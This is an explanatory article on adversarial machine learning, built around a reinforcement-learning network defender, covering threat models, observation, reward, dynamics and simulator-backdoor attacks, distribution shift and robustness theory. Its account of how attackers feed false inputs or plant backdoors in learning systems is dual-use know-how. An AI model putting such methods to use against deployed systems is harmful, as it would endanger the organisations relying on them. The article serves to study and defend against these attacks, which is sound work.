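# How attackers manipulate observations, rewards and environments to make machine learning systems fail

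## How a learning system can be fed false input

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and defences against them. Such a program gets information about the world only from the data it learns from, the scores that rate its behaviour during learning, and the readings it receives in use. An attacker who can alter any of these may be able to make the program fail without changing its code. For example, a spam filter might pass a fraudulent message, or a self-driving car might misread a road sign.

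Suppose a company uses a program to guard its network. Every few minutes, the program reads security alerts and decides whether to leave each computer alone or isolate it, which here means disconnecting it, restoring it from a clean copy and reconnecting it. Isolating an infected computer stops an intruder, but if the computer is healthy, it only interrupts someone's work. Programmers can write rules for this choice by hand, but researchers in autonomous cyber defence try to have the program learn them through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, gets a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well.

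### Once round the loop

Each turn begins with a state, which is the complete condition of the network, including which computers the intruder controls, what every process is doing and what every disk holds. No program could take all of this in. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a guide from a workshop of 25 specialists, that one workstation's disk alone may hold a terabyte. The program instead gets an observation, a short list of numbers that other software derives from logs and alerts. Often this is just one bit per computer, recording whether a detector has found a compromise. The observation may also be late. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a study of network defence with guidance from a language model, the defender receives delayed signs of a break-in and is never given the intruder's position.

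The program then takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Hicks and colleagues give typical values of −2 when a computer is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for making no intervention. Finally, the network moves to its next state, which depends partly on the program's action. The employees and the intruder also affect it, because the "environment" in this framework means everything except the learning program.

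A Markov decision process (MDP) puts the loop into symbols as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards and a discount factor. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and these probabilities together make up the dynamics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the network got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

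$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

With the three rewards above, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single computer, an attacker does more damage by permanently hiding an infection than by raising false alarms. If the program leaves an infected computer alone for good, every turn brings −2 + 0.1 = −1.9, and the discounted total is −1.9/(1 − 0.9) = −19. If the program isolates it at once and the infection ends there, the total is −1 + (0.1 × 9) = −0.1. For a healthy computer, the total is +1 if the program leaves it alone and −0.1 if the program needlessly isolates it once. Permanently hiding an infection therefore lowers the defender's total by 18.9 points, while a single false alarm lowers it by 1.1 and false alarms on every turn lower it by 11.

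Since the program cannot see the state, a partially observable MDP (POMDP) is a better model. It adds a set of possible observations and a rule $O(o \mid s, a)$ for how likely each one is. The policy now depends on the observation, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, or on the history of observations.

Reward schemes differ, and an attacker can learn from the differences. CAGE 2 is a simulated network that many researchers use as a benchmark. According to *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), its scoring deducts 0.1 per turn for each compromised user computer beyond the first, 1 for each compromised server, 1 for a restore, and 10 when the intruder carries out its final "impact" action. Ignoring discounting and the risk of spread, restoring an infected desktop improves the score only if the desktop would otherwise stay infected for more than ten turns. An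 intruder who knew this would have good reason to stay quietly on desktops.

### Where an attacker can reach in

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) identify four points in each loop where an attacker can interfere: the state, the observation the program receives, the action it sends out, and the reward it gets back. An attacker can also work through other agents or the training data. In the company network, these routes require very different levels of access.

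An attacker's easiest method is to break in and behave unlike the intruders the program met in training. This requires no tampering, because the intruder is part of the program's environment. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) count agents with a malicious policy among the attacker's tools. Hicks and colleagues warn that most training environments contain only intruders with a fixed strategy, and that policies learned there are likely to transfer badly. The benchmark in *Ask the Expert* has two such intruders, one that heads straight for the operational server and one that sweeps through the sections of the network first.

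An observation attack replaces the true observation $o_t$ with a false one, $o_t^\dagger$, and the program draws its action from $\pi(o_t^\dagger)$. An intruder who controls one computer may be able to do this by suppressing or inventing entries in its log. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) treats this kind of access as the typical starting point. The intruder does not thereby control sensors elsewhere on the network, so the forged log may contradict other evidence. Outsiders can sometimes write to a log too, by sending traffic that the network records, which matters most when a language model reads the log.

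An attacker who changes the dynamics can leave the observations accurate. Suppose the intruder corrupts the clean copy from which the company restores its computers. The program isolates an infected machine, as it should, but the machine comes back infected, so the action no longer has the result it had in training. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the program's decision, whereas altered dynamics change the resulting state directly. They add that both can also happen by accident, through a failing sensor or a simulator that gets the physics wrong. In the company, altering the dynamics would usually take administrator rights or an insider.

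A false reward affects a program only while it is learning, whether in training or after deployment. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an intrusion detector whose rewards come from measurements such as processor load, free memory and network traffic. An intruder on such a network could change the reward by starting and stopping resource-intensive jobs. If the reward comes from a simulator, only someone with access to the simulator can change it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) considers an attacker who tampers with about 5% of a learning defender's rewards, and others who falsify the states it observes.

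Companies can hardly let a program learn by trial and error on a network they depend on, so they usually train it in a simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies how a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The simulator's developers could do this, as could anyone able to slip changes into their code. An ordinary intruder can influence the training only if the company retrains the program on its own logs, since the intruder's activity adds to those logs.

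McMahan and colleagues also allow for attacks on the action itself, in which the program sends one command and the network receives another. The attacker must control the channel that carries the commands, and an attacker with that much power has little need to deceive the program.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Security researchers call a statement of these three things a threat model. Two attacks that look alike can differ greatly in how worrying they are, depending on their threat models.

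*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks by when they occur. Poisoning corrupts what a system learns from, while deployment-time attacks target a system that is already trained. When the target is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, researchers call the deployment-time attack evasion. Backdoors involve both stages, since the attacker must plant the behaviour and later supply the input that triggers it.

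As for the goal, an untargeted attack accepts any failure and a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong behaviour. McMahan and colleagues write both as a single problem. The attacker picks an attack strategy $\nu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, g_0 + \gamma g_1 + \gamma^2 g_2 + \cdots \right]$$

where $g$ is the attacker's own reward, which can depend on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward, and $g_t$ is its value on turn $t$. Setting $g = -r$ gives the untargeted attack, which drives the victim's reward as low as possible. For the targeted attack, $g$ is 1 whenever the victim's action matches a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, the one the attacker wants it to follow, and 0 otherwise. Older work can confuse readers here. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call an attack targeted when it singles out particular users or samples, whatever the resulting error.

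When the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is another MDP, which the attacker can solve with ordinary reinforcement learning. McMahan and colleagues prove that the computation this requires grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But if the attacker can falsify observations, even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. The result assumes an attacker who sees the true state, the observation, the action and the reward on every turn, whereas a real intruder in the company network would see far less.

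An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the victim system's internals, to black-box, where the attacker can only watch and query it, with grey-box cases in between. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence is in use and designs the attack against it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that normal users have. That is reasonable for an online service that answers anyone's queries, but it fits the company network less well. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) criticises several published attacks for assuming that the attacker can freely query the detector, which would not be possible in practice. Our intruder mostly finds out that the program has detected it when it loses control of a machine. However, Biggio and Roli note that attackers always know something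 about their target. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows roughly what it looks for, and can train a substitute, design the attack on that, and hope the attack also works on the real detector.

An attack budget limits how much the attacker may change. In the notation of McMahan and colleagues, the attacker must pick the false observation from a permitted set $\mathcal{B}(o)$ that depends on the true one. For images the set usually contains pictures in which no pixel differs by more than some small $\epsilon$. That makes little sense for a row of yes-or-no alerts, where a natural budget is the number of computers whose alerts the attacker can falsify. Malware has a constraint of its own, since the altered program must still do its damage. For poisoning, the budget is often a share of the training data, and here there is an old theoretical limit. Papernot and colleagues cite a proof that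 no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ unless the corrupted fraction $\beta$ satisfies

$$\beta \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

To keep errors to 10%, the attacker must control no more than one example in eleven.

### From spam to game-playing programs

That proof is by Kearns and Li, whose work NIST's taxonomy dates to 1988, but the field developed around spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a message past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Spammers were misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting their text inside images, as Biggio and Roli recount. About a decade after the first spam papers, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep neural network misclassify a picture. They called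 the altered pictures adversarial examples. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They attacked trained policies in four Atari games and found that changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. Kos and Song (2017) independently reached similar conclusions in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*.

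### The standard kinds of distribution shift

Developers who test a trained program on held-out data assume that it will meet the same kind of data in use. Papernot and colleagues observe that most attacks break this assumption by altering the data's distribution during or after training. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and statisticians classify it into types whether or not it is deliberate. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct answer, their joint distribution is $p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$, and different parts of it can change.

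In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers who buy different things in different seasons while fraudsters keep using the same methods.

In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the examples within each class look the same as before. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) simulates a high-threat period this way, by raising the share of malware in a collection of apps from a small minority to 80%. Such a shift can have a large effect on a detector. Suppose a feature appears in half of all malware and in 5% of harmless apps. If 1% of apps are malware, an app with the feature is malicious about 9% of the time. If 80% are malware, it is malicious about 98% of the time.

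Concept drift is a change over time in $p(y \mid x)$, so the correct answer for the same input changes. Early spam had giveaway subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", but *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) describes how spammers responded to filters by trying to make their messages indistinguishable from legitimate mail. A friendly subject line is then no longer good evidence that a message is legitimate. This kind of shift is hard to notice because, as *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out in its work on detecting network attacks, the inputs can keep exactly the same distribution while the detector's decision boundary becomes wrong.

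*ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, acknowledges that security researchers often use "concept drift" for all three types. It identifies the continual evolution of malware as the main cause of drift in its field. People therefore cause much of that drift, though someone who writes new malware may not have a particular detector in mind.

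## How deliberate shift differs from accidental shift

A malware author who is targeting a particular detector can choose each change for its effect on it. To state the difference precisely, let $P$ be the distribution of the training data, $Q$ the distribution the system meets in use, and $f$ the trained model. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the output $f(x)$ is when the correct answer for input $x$ is $y$, and the model's performance in use is its average loss over $Q$.

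Under accidental shift, $Q$ normally does not depend on $f$. Shoppers buy different things in December whichever fraud detector their bank runs. Under adversarial shift, someone chooses $Q$ with $f$ in view:

$$Q_f = \arg\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(P)$ is the set of distributions that the attack budget allows. This objective describes an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the probability that $f(x)$ equals one chosen output. Real attackers have limited knowledge and time, so they search towards the maximum but rarely reach it.

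$Q_f$ depends on the detector $f$, which matters when defenders test a replacement. Suppose a company replaces $f$ with $g$ and tests $g$ on the malware that got past $f$. That test measures the loss of $g$ on $Q_f$, but attackers will move on to $Q_g$, where the loss may be much higher.

### From single inputs to whole distributions

Most research on adversarial examples takes one input at a time and looks for the worst nearby version of it, without mentioning distributions. This description agrees with the distributional one if the budget limits the Wasserstein-infinity distance, $W_\infty$. If $P$ and $Q$ are differently shaped heaps of the same sand, $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the farthest any grain must move when reshaping one heap into the other in the way that keeps that distance as short as possible.

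Write $\phi(x)$ for the model's loss on $x$, with the correct answer held fixed. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that, under a mild technical condition on the loss,

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\phi(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\,\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\phi(x')\right]$$

where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. On the left, the attacker picks the worst distribution within distance $\varepsilon$. On the right, the attacker takes each input separately and moves it to the worst point within $\varepsilon$. The reasoning is short. Anyone who builds an allowed $Q$ moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$, so the result cannot be worse than moving every input to its own worst point. And moving every input to its worst point produces a distribution that is itself within the budget.

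The equality holds only if every move is capped. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) compares this cap with Wasserstein constraints that limit only an average of the distances moved, and finds that the worst-case loss under those constraints is at least as high. An attacker limited only on average can leave most inputs unchanged and move a few of them a long way. This may better describe an intruder who can completely rewrite one computer's log but cannot touch the others.

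### Why choosing the direction matters so much

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and classifies the input by whether the score is above or below zero. If a classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and every feature changes by 0.01, up or down, each change raises or lowers the score by 0.0001.

If the signs are random, most of these contributions cancel, and the typical total is $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signs so that every contribution pushes the same way, and the total is $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$. Each feature changes by the same amount in both cases, but the attacker's effect is a hundred times larger.

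Suppose the classifier gets an input right with a score of 0.5. The attacker can flip the decision with half the allowed change. A random change would have to move the score fifty times as far as it typically does, and the chance of that is below one in $10^{500}$, so testing with random changes would almost certainly never reveal the failure.

In general, if the weights are $w$ and each feature changes by $\varepsilon$, random signs typically move the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ ($\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of squared weights), while signs chosen by an attacker move it by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ ($\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values). If the weights are equal, the attacker's shift is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of features. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier perfectly. Someone who guesses 55%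 of the signs correctly still moves the score by 0.1 in this example, ten times the random effect, which helps explain why attacks designed on a rough substitute can work on the real system.

Neural networks are not linear, but *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning* (Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with singling out the networks' largely linear behaviour as the main cause of adversarial examples. Izmailov and colleagues trained three classifiers, two of them nonlinear, to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in images of 784 pixels. They then altered pixels at random and kept each change that pushed the score the wrong way. Many of the altered pixels lay near the edges of the image, where the training images barely vary. A weight on such a pixel adds nearly the same amount to every score in training, so it does no harm there, but an attacker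 can exploit it. Removing the pixels that barely vary left 298 and helped very little. Keeping only the 17 pixels that carried the most information about the digit cut the error rates under attack substantially, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy to some extent. These results fit the arithmetic for equal weights, under which the attacker's advantage over random changes would fall from 28 times with 784 pixels to 17 times with 298, and to about 4 times with 17.

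### What this does to testing and defence

Tests on typical inputs can give a false sense of security about attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added random noise to a photograph and found that their classifier mistook 0.21% of the noisy copies for a frog. A tester who tried a thousand copies would see about two mistakes and might reasonably be satisfied. But when the researchers deliberately searched for an image that the classifier would mistake for a frog, they found one about fourteen times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

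A failed search for attacks is only weak evidence that a model is robust. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of models by their resistance to attack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn that evaluations often overestimate robustness. They invite outsiders to try attacks adapted to each defence.

Accidental shift can still be severe. Without any attack, one of the models in Ford and colleagues' study classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% once the same kind of noisy images had gone through ordinary JPEG compression. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) points out that a model that outperforms another under one strength of shift can do worse when the shift is only slightly stronger. An attacker will look for that strength, while a developer facing only accidental shift may be lucky and never meet it.

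An attacker also changes how often failures happen. Suppose the program that guards our company's network misreads one pattern of alerts in 100,000. If the patterns arise by chance, the program will rarely fail. But an intruder who discovers the misread pattern and can reproduce it will do so on every visit, so for that intruder the error rate is 100%. Security here depends little on the error rate measured in testing and mostly on how hard it is to find a failing input and how reliably the attacker can repeat it.

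Defences then provoke new shifts. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts malware detection with AI coding assistants. Programming languages also change, but slowly, and nobody changes them to make the assistant fail. Malware authors revise their methods daily, so a detector can score well on a benchmark built from a snapshot by fitting that snapshot. The paper adds that retraining a classifier on attacks can move its decision boundary and cause mistakes on inputs it used to get right. This is a position paper, and three of its five authors work for the security company CrowdStrike. It concedes that the contest between attackers and defenders is hard to measure, but the mechanism follows from the definition above, because $Q_f$ changes when $f$ does.

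### When the data react to the model

A distribution can depend on the model without anyone wanting the model to fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a quiet country road after a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road jams and the prediction becomes wrong. The app caused this shift, but the shift is still accidental because nobody set out to make the app fail.

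People who want a favourable decision from a model are closer to being attackers. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school that used the number of books to choose its pupils would soon face parents with attics full of unread ones. The paper turns this into a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A player called Contestant, who knows $f$, may then change the input from $x$ to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$, and picks the $x'$ that maximises

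$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury scores a point when the decision is correct for the original $x$.

Jury can therefore anticipate the change. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will buy at most 49 books, because 50 would cost 2. If the school sets the bar at 150, exactly the families who started with more than 100 will reach it. The decisions are as accurate as they were before anyone cheated, but families with between 101 and 149 books now have to buy more to get places they would have got anyway. An honest family in that range that refuses to buy them loses its place.

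Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to Jury's best possible score when the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$ is "separable", meaning it has the form $\max\{0,\, c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$. They prove that for general costs even a good approximation is NP-hard. They also tested the method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, with costs that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose. It beat a standard classifier even when they had the costs partly wrong and the spammers did only a little gaming. For security, this means a feature is worth relying on if attackers lose a lot by faking it. For example, a spammer trying to spread a malicious link can't remove the link without defeating the purpose of the message.

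Contestant is not quite an attacker, however, because both players succeed when a strong pupil gets into a good school. The attacker in the definition of $Q_f$ gains exactly when the model loses.

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), drops the assumption about what people want. It only supposes that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives rise to a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and asks what happens if the developer keeps retraining on the latest data:

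$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Retraining may cycle forever. In one of the paper's examples, the model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error $(y-\theta)^2$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if $\theta$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. In a security setting, $\theta$ could be the predicted probability that the next intrusion will come by email, where the intruders use email only when the defender does not expect it. If the model starts at 1, the intruders avoid email, so retraining gives 0. The intruders then switch to email, so retraining gives 1, and the cycle repeats. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly but is as wrong as possible about the next outcome, with a loss of 1. The best choice is to stay at one half, which has a loss of 0.25, but a developer who only fits the latest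 data will not find it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data do not react too strongly to the model. They call $\mathcal{D}$ $\varepsilon$-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. They measure this movement by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. For the squared error in the example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the data must move less than the model does. If intruders switch completely as $\theta$ crosses one half, the data are not $\varepsilon$-sensitive for any $\varepsilon$. If they reacted gradually, and the share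 of intrusions by email were $1 - \theta/2$, then $\varepsilon$ would be 0.5 and retraining from 0 would give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching two thirds.

A model can settle and still predict poorly. At two thirds, the average squared error is about 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 the defender could get by always guessing one half. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining leaves it unchanged, and "performatively optimal" if no other model would do better, with each judged on the data it brings about. Neither property implies the other.

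Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are a case of performative prediction, since an attacker builds them in response to a particular model. They also argue that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked versions of its own inputs, amounts to a step-by-step form of the same retraining. The mathematics fits, but two of the framework's assumptions suit attackers poorly. First, the basic version assumes that the data react to each model as if it were the first ever deployed, whereas attackers remember what worked last time. Second, the convergence results assume that the data react smoothly to changes in the model, which *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies as the main difference from models like that of Hardt and colleagues, which begin from what people want. An attacker who finds a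 gap will put all their effort into exploiting it, so their reaction is not smooth.

### One kind of robustness or two?

Ford and colleagues argue that a model's resistance to attacks is closely connected to how well it copes with accidental problems such as bad weather and faulty cameras, because both depend on the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Testing a model with random noise shows how big that set is, while attacking it shows how near the set is to the original input. Developers would save a great deal of work if improving either kind of robustness also improved the other.

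For a linear model, one determines the other. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate $\mu$, then the nearest error lies at distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the area below it. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1\%$, this gives $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it does affect how far the noise itself travels. A small colour picture from the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$ away. A 1% error rate at distance 5.54 thus implies an error at 0.23, more than twenty times closer. This is the linear-classifier example again, seen from the other side.

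Ford and colleagues then measured real neural networks and found that, for most test images, the nearest error they could find was at about the distance given by the linear formula. Adversarial examples can therefore be explained without assuming anything strange about neural networks. Any model that makes some mistakes in noise will have mistakes close by, unless its error set has an unusual shape. Ford and colleagues also cite a theorem that holds for every model, whatever the shape of its error set. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean image could in principle be farther from an error.

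They also tested trained models on a benchmark with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity, and the results were more mixed. Adversarial training improved the average result about as much as training on random noise did, and it helped more with blur. But it made the model worse in fog and when the contrast changed. With the most severe change of contrast, the adversarially trained model got 55% of images right, against 85% for a model with no special training. A drop of 30 points would be very hard to explain if the two kinds of robustness were a single property.

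The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a model that fails in random noise will probably fail under attack too, which makes noise an easy first test. Ford and colleagues tried several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved performance in noise. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand attack, as the frog shows. The sample was also small, with only a handful of models tested on two image collections. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) notes that later studies of robustness to shift compared more than two hundred models.

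Work from 2025 helps to explain why robustness carries over in some cases and not in others. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves a bound that connects the two directly:

$$\text{risk after the shift} \;\le\; \text{risk under attacks of size } R \;+\; \frac{\mu}{R}$$

In this formula $\mu$ is the average distance the shift moves inputs, not an error rate. At most a share $\mu/R$ of inputs can move farther than $R$, and resistance to attacks of size $R$ covers the rest. For a shift of 0.05 and attacks of size 0.5, the extra term $\mu/R$ is 10%, which gives a useful guarantee. But ordinary changes in a picture are often very large by this measure. If the shift is the noise at distance 5.54 and the model resists attacks of size 1, the extra term is 554%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Fog and changed contrast also alter almost every pixel. *Algorithms for Adversarially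 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats a more general argument from 2020 that small, imperceptible changes cannot represent lighting, weather or camera defects.

Training against attacks also changes which features a model relies on, so size is not the only thing that matters. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies models that learn a misleading shortcut. In a standard example, most waterbirds in a set of photographs appear in front of water. A model trained on these photographs may learn to rely on the background and then fail on a duck in a wood. Earlier work found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues show that it can also make a model rely on them less, depending on how strongly the shortcut is correlated with the right answer and how easy each feature is to read.

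A simplified version of their set-up, with one number for the bird and one for the background, shows how this can happen. Suppose the bird feature averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for land birds. The background feature is also +1 or −1, but it matches the bird in only 70% of the pictures, so its average for waterbirds is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. An attacker who shifts both features by 0.2 towards the wrong answer reduces the bird's average from 1 to 0.8 and the background's from 0.4 to 0.2. The background has lost half of its signal and the bird only a fifth, so a model trained on the attacked pictures is likely to rely more on the bird. If the background matches in 95% of the pictures, its average falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the two features lose about the same share. Which one gains then depends on which has the larger average. If the bird feature averages 2, it loses only a tenth and the model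 improves, but if it averages 0.5, it loses two fifths and the model relies more on the background.

This matches what Wang and colleagues report for attacks that may change every feature by the same small amount. When the shortcut was moderately reliable, training on attacked data made models more robust to a change of backgrounds across a broad range of conditions. When the shortcut was very reliable, this training helped only if the true feature was the easier of the two. Their proofs concern linear classifiers and their experiments use artificial data, so a developer cannot use them to determine which case a large image model falls into. The results are still evidence against any general answer to the dispute, since the same training method can help or harm depending on the data.

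## False observations given to a working system

When an intruder deletes an alert from an infected computer's log, the computer stays infected and the program guarding the network follows the same policy, but it now acts on a false reading. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized attacks of this kind as the state-adversarial MDP, which later work has built on. It is an ordinary MDP with an added set $B(s)$ of allowed false readings for each true state $s$.

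At each step, an adversary $\nu$ picks a state $\nu(s)$ from the set $B(s)$ and shows it to the agent. The agent draws its action from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$. Unlike in a POMDP, where a fixed rule determines how likely each observation is, the adversary knows the policy and can choose the observation that harms the agent most.

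$B(s)$ is the attack budget. For example, it might contain the states within a sensor's measurement error. In most of the experiments below, the adversary may change each number in the observation by at most a small $\epsilon$.

### The best attack on a fixed policy

As the first section mentioned, the attacker of a fixed policy faces an MDP too, with the victim as one more part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state $s$, "acts" by choosing a false state $\hat{s}$, and receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The next state then follows with probability

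$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Since this is an ordinary MDP, a best attack exists, and the value it leaves to the victim satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s') \right]$$

This is the standard equation for the value of a policy, with an added minimum over the false readings. Because of the term $\gamma\tilde{V}(s')$, the attacker has to plan ahead, and it can be worth letting the victim do fairly well now if that leads the victim to a worse state later.

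### Why there may be no best defence

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither randomness nor memory. Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states and two actions to show that such a policy may not exist under attack. The agent earns a point for action 2 in state 1, and for action 1 in states 2 and 3. Without an attack, the best policy earns a point every turn from any starting state, which is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$.

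If the adversary can show the agent any state, it can show state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The agent then picks the wrong action every time and earns 0.

An agent that chooses its actions by tossing a coin ignores what it sees, so the adversary can't affect it, and it earns 50 from every state. An agent that always takes action 1 also ignores what it sees, but it earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and 0 from state 1, where action 1 leaves it stuck. Neither agent is better from every state, and no memoryless policy beats both. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, an agent must take action 1 there whichever state the adversary shows it, including state 1. It will then also take action 1 when it really is in state 1, and earn 0.

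Memory can help an agent cope with false observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests an agent on a small grid with a target and some traps, where an adversary can misreport the agent's position by one square. The agent used a lookup table, so the attack could not exploit the quirks of a neural network, but the adversary still repeatedly steered it into a trap. When the researchers then fixed the adversary's strategy and searched for the best controller against it, one with eight memory states earned almost the full reward. This result is encouraging, but the adversary could not adapt to the new controller.

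Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, build on a proof that a best robust policy does exist, and is the same as the ordinary best policy, if no false reading in the allowed set would change the best action. They think this condition holds in most practical tasks, which is plausible when the attacker can only alter pixels slightly. It does not hold in the company network, where the attacker tries to make an infected computer look healthy, because the best action is different for infected and healthy computers.

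Even without a best policy, there is a limit on how much an attack can cost. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{s}\left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

The total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. The coin-tossing agent chooses actions with the same probabilities in every state, so its distance is 0 and it loses no reward.

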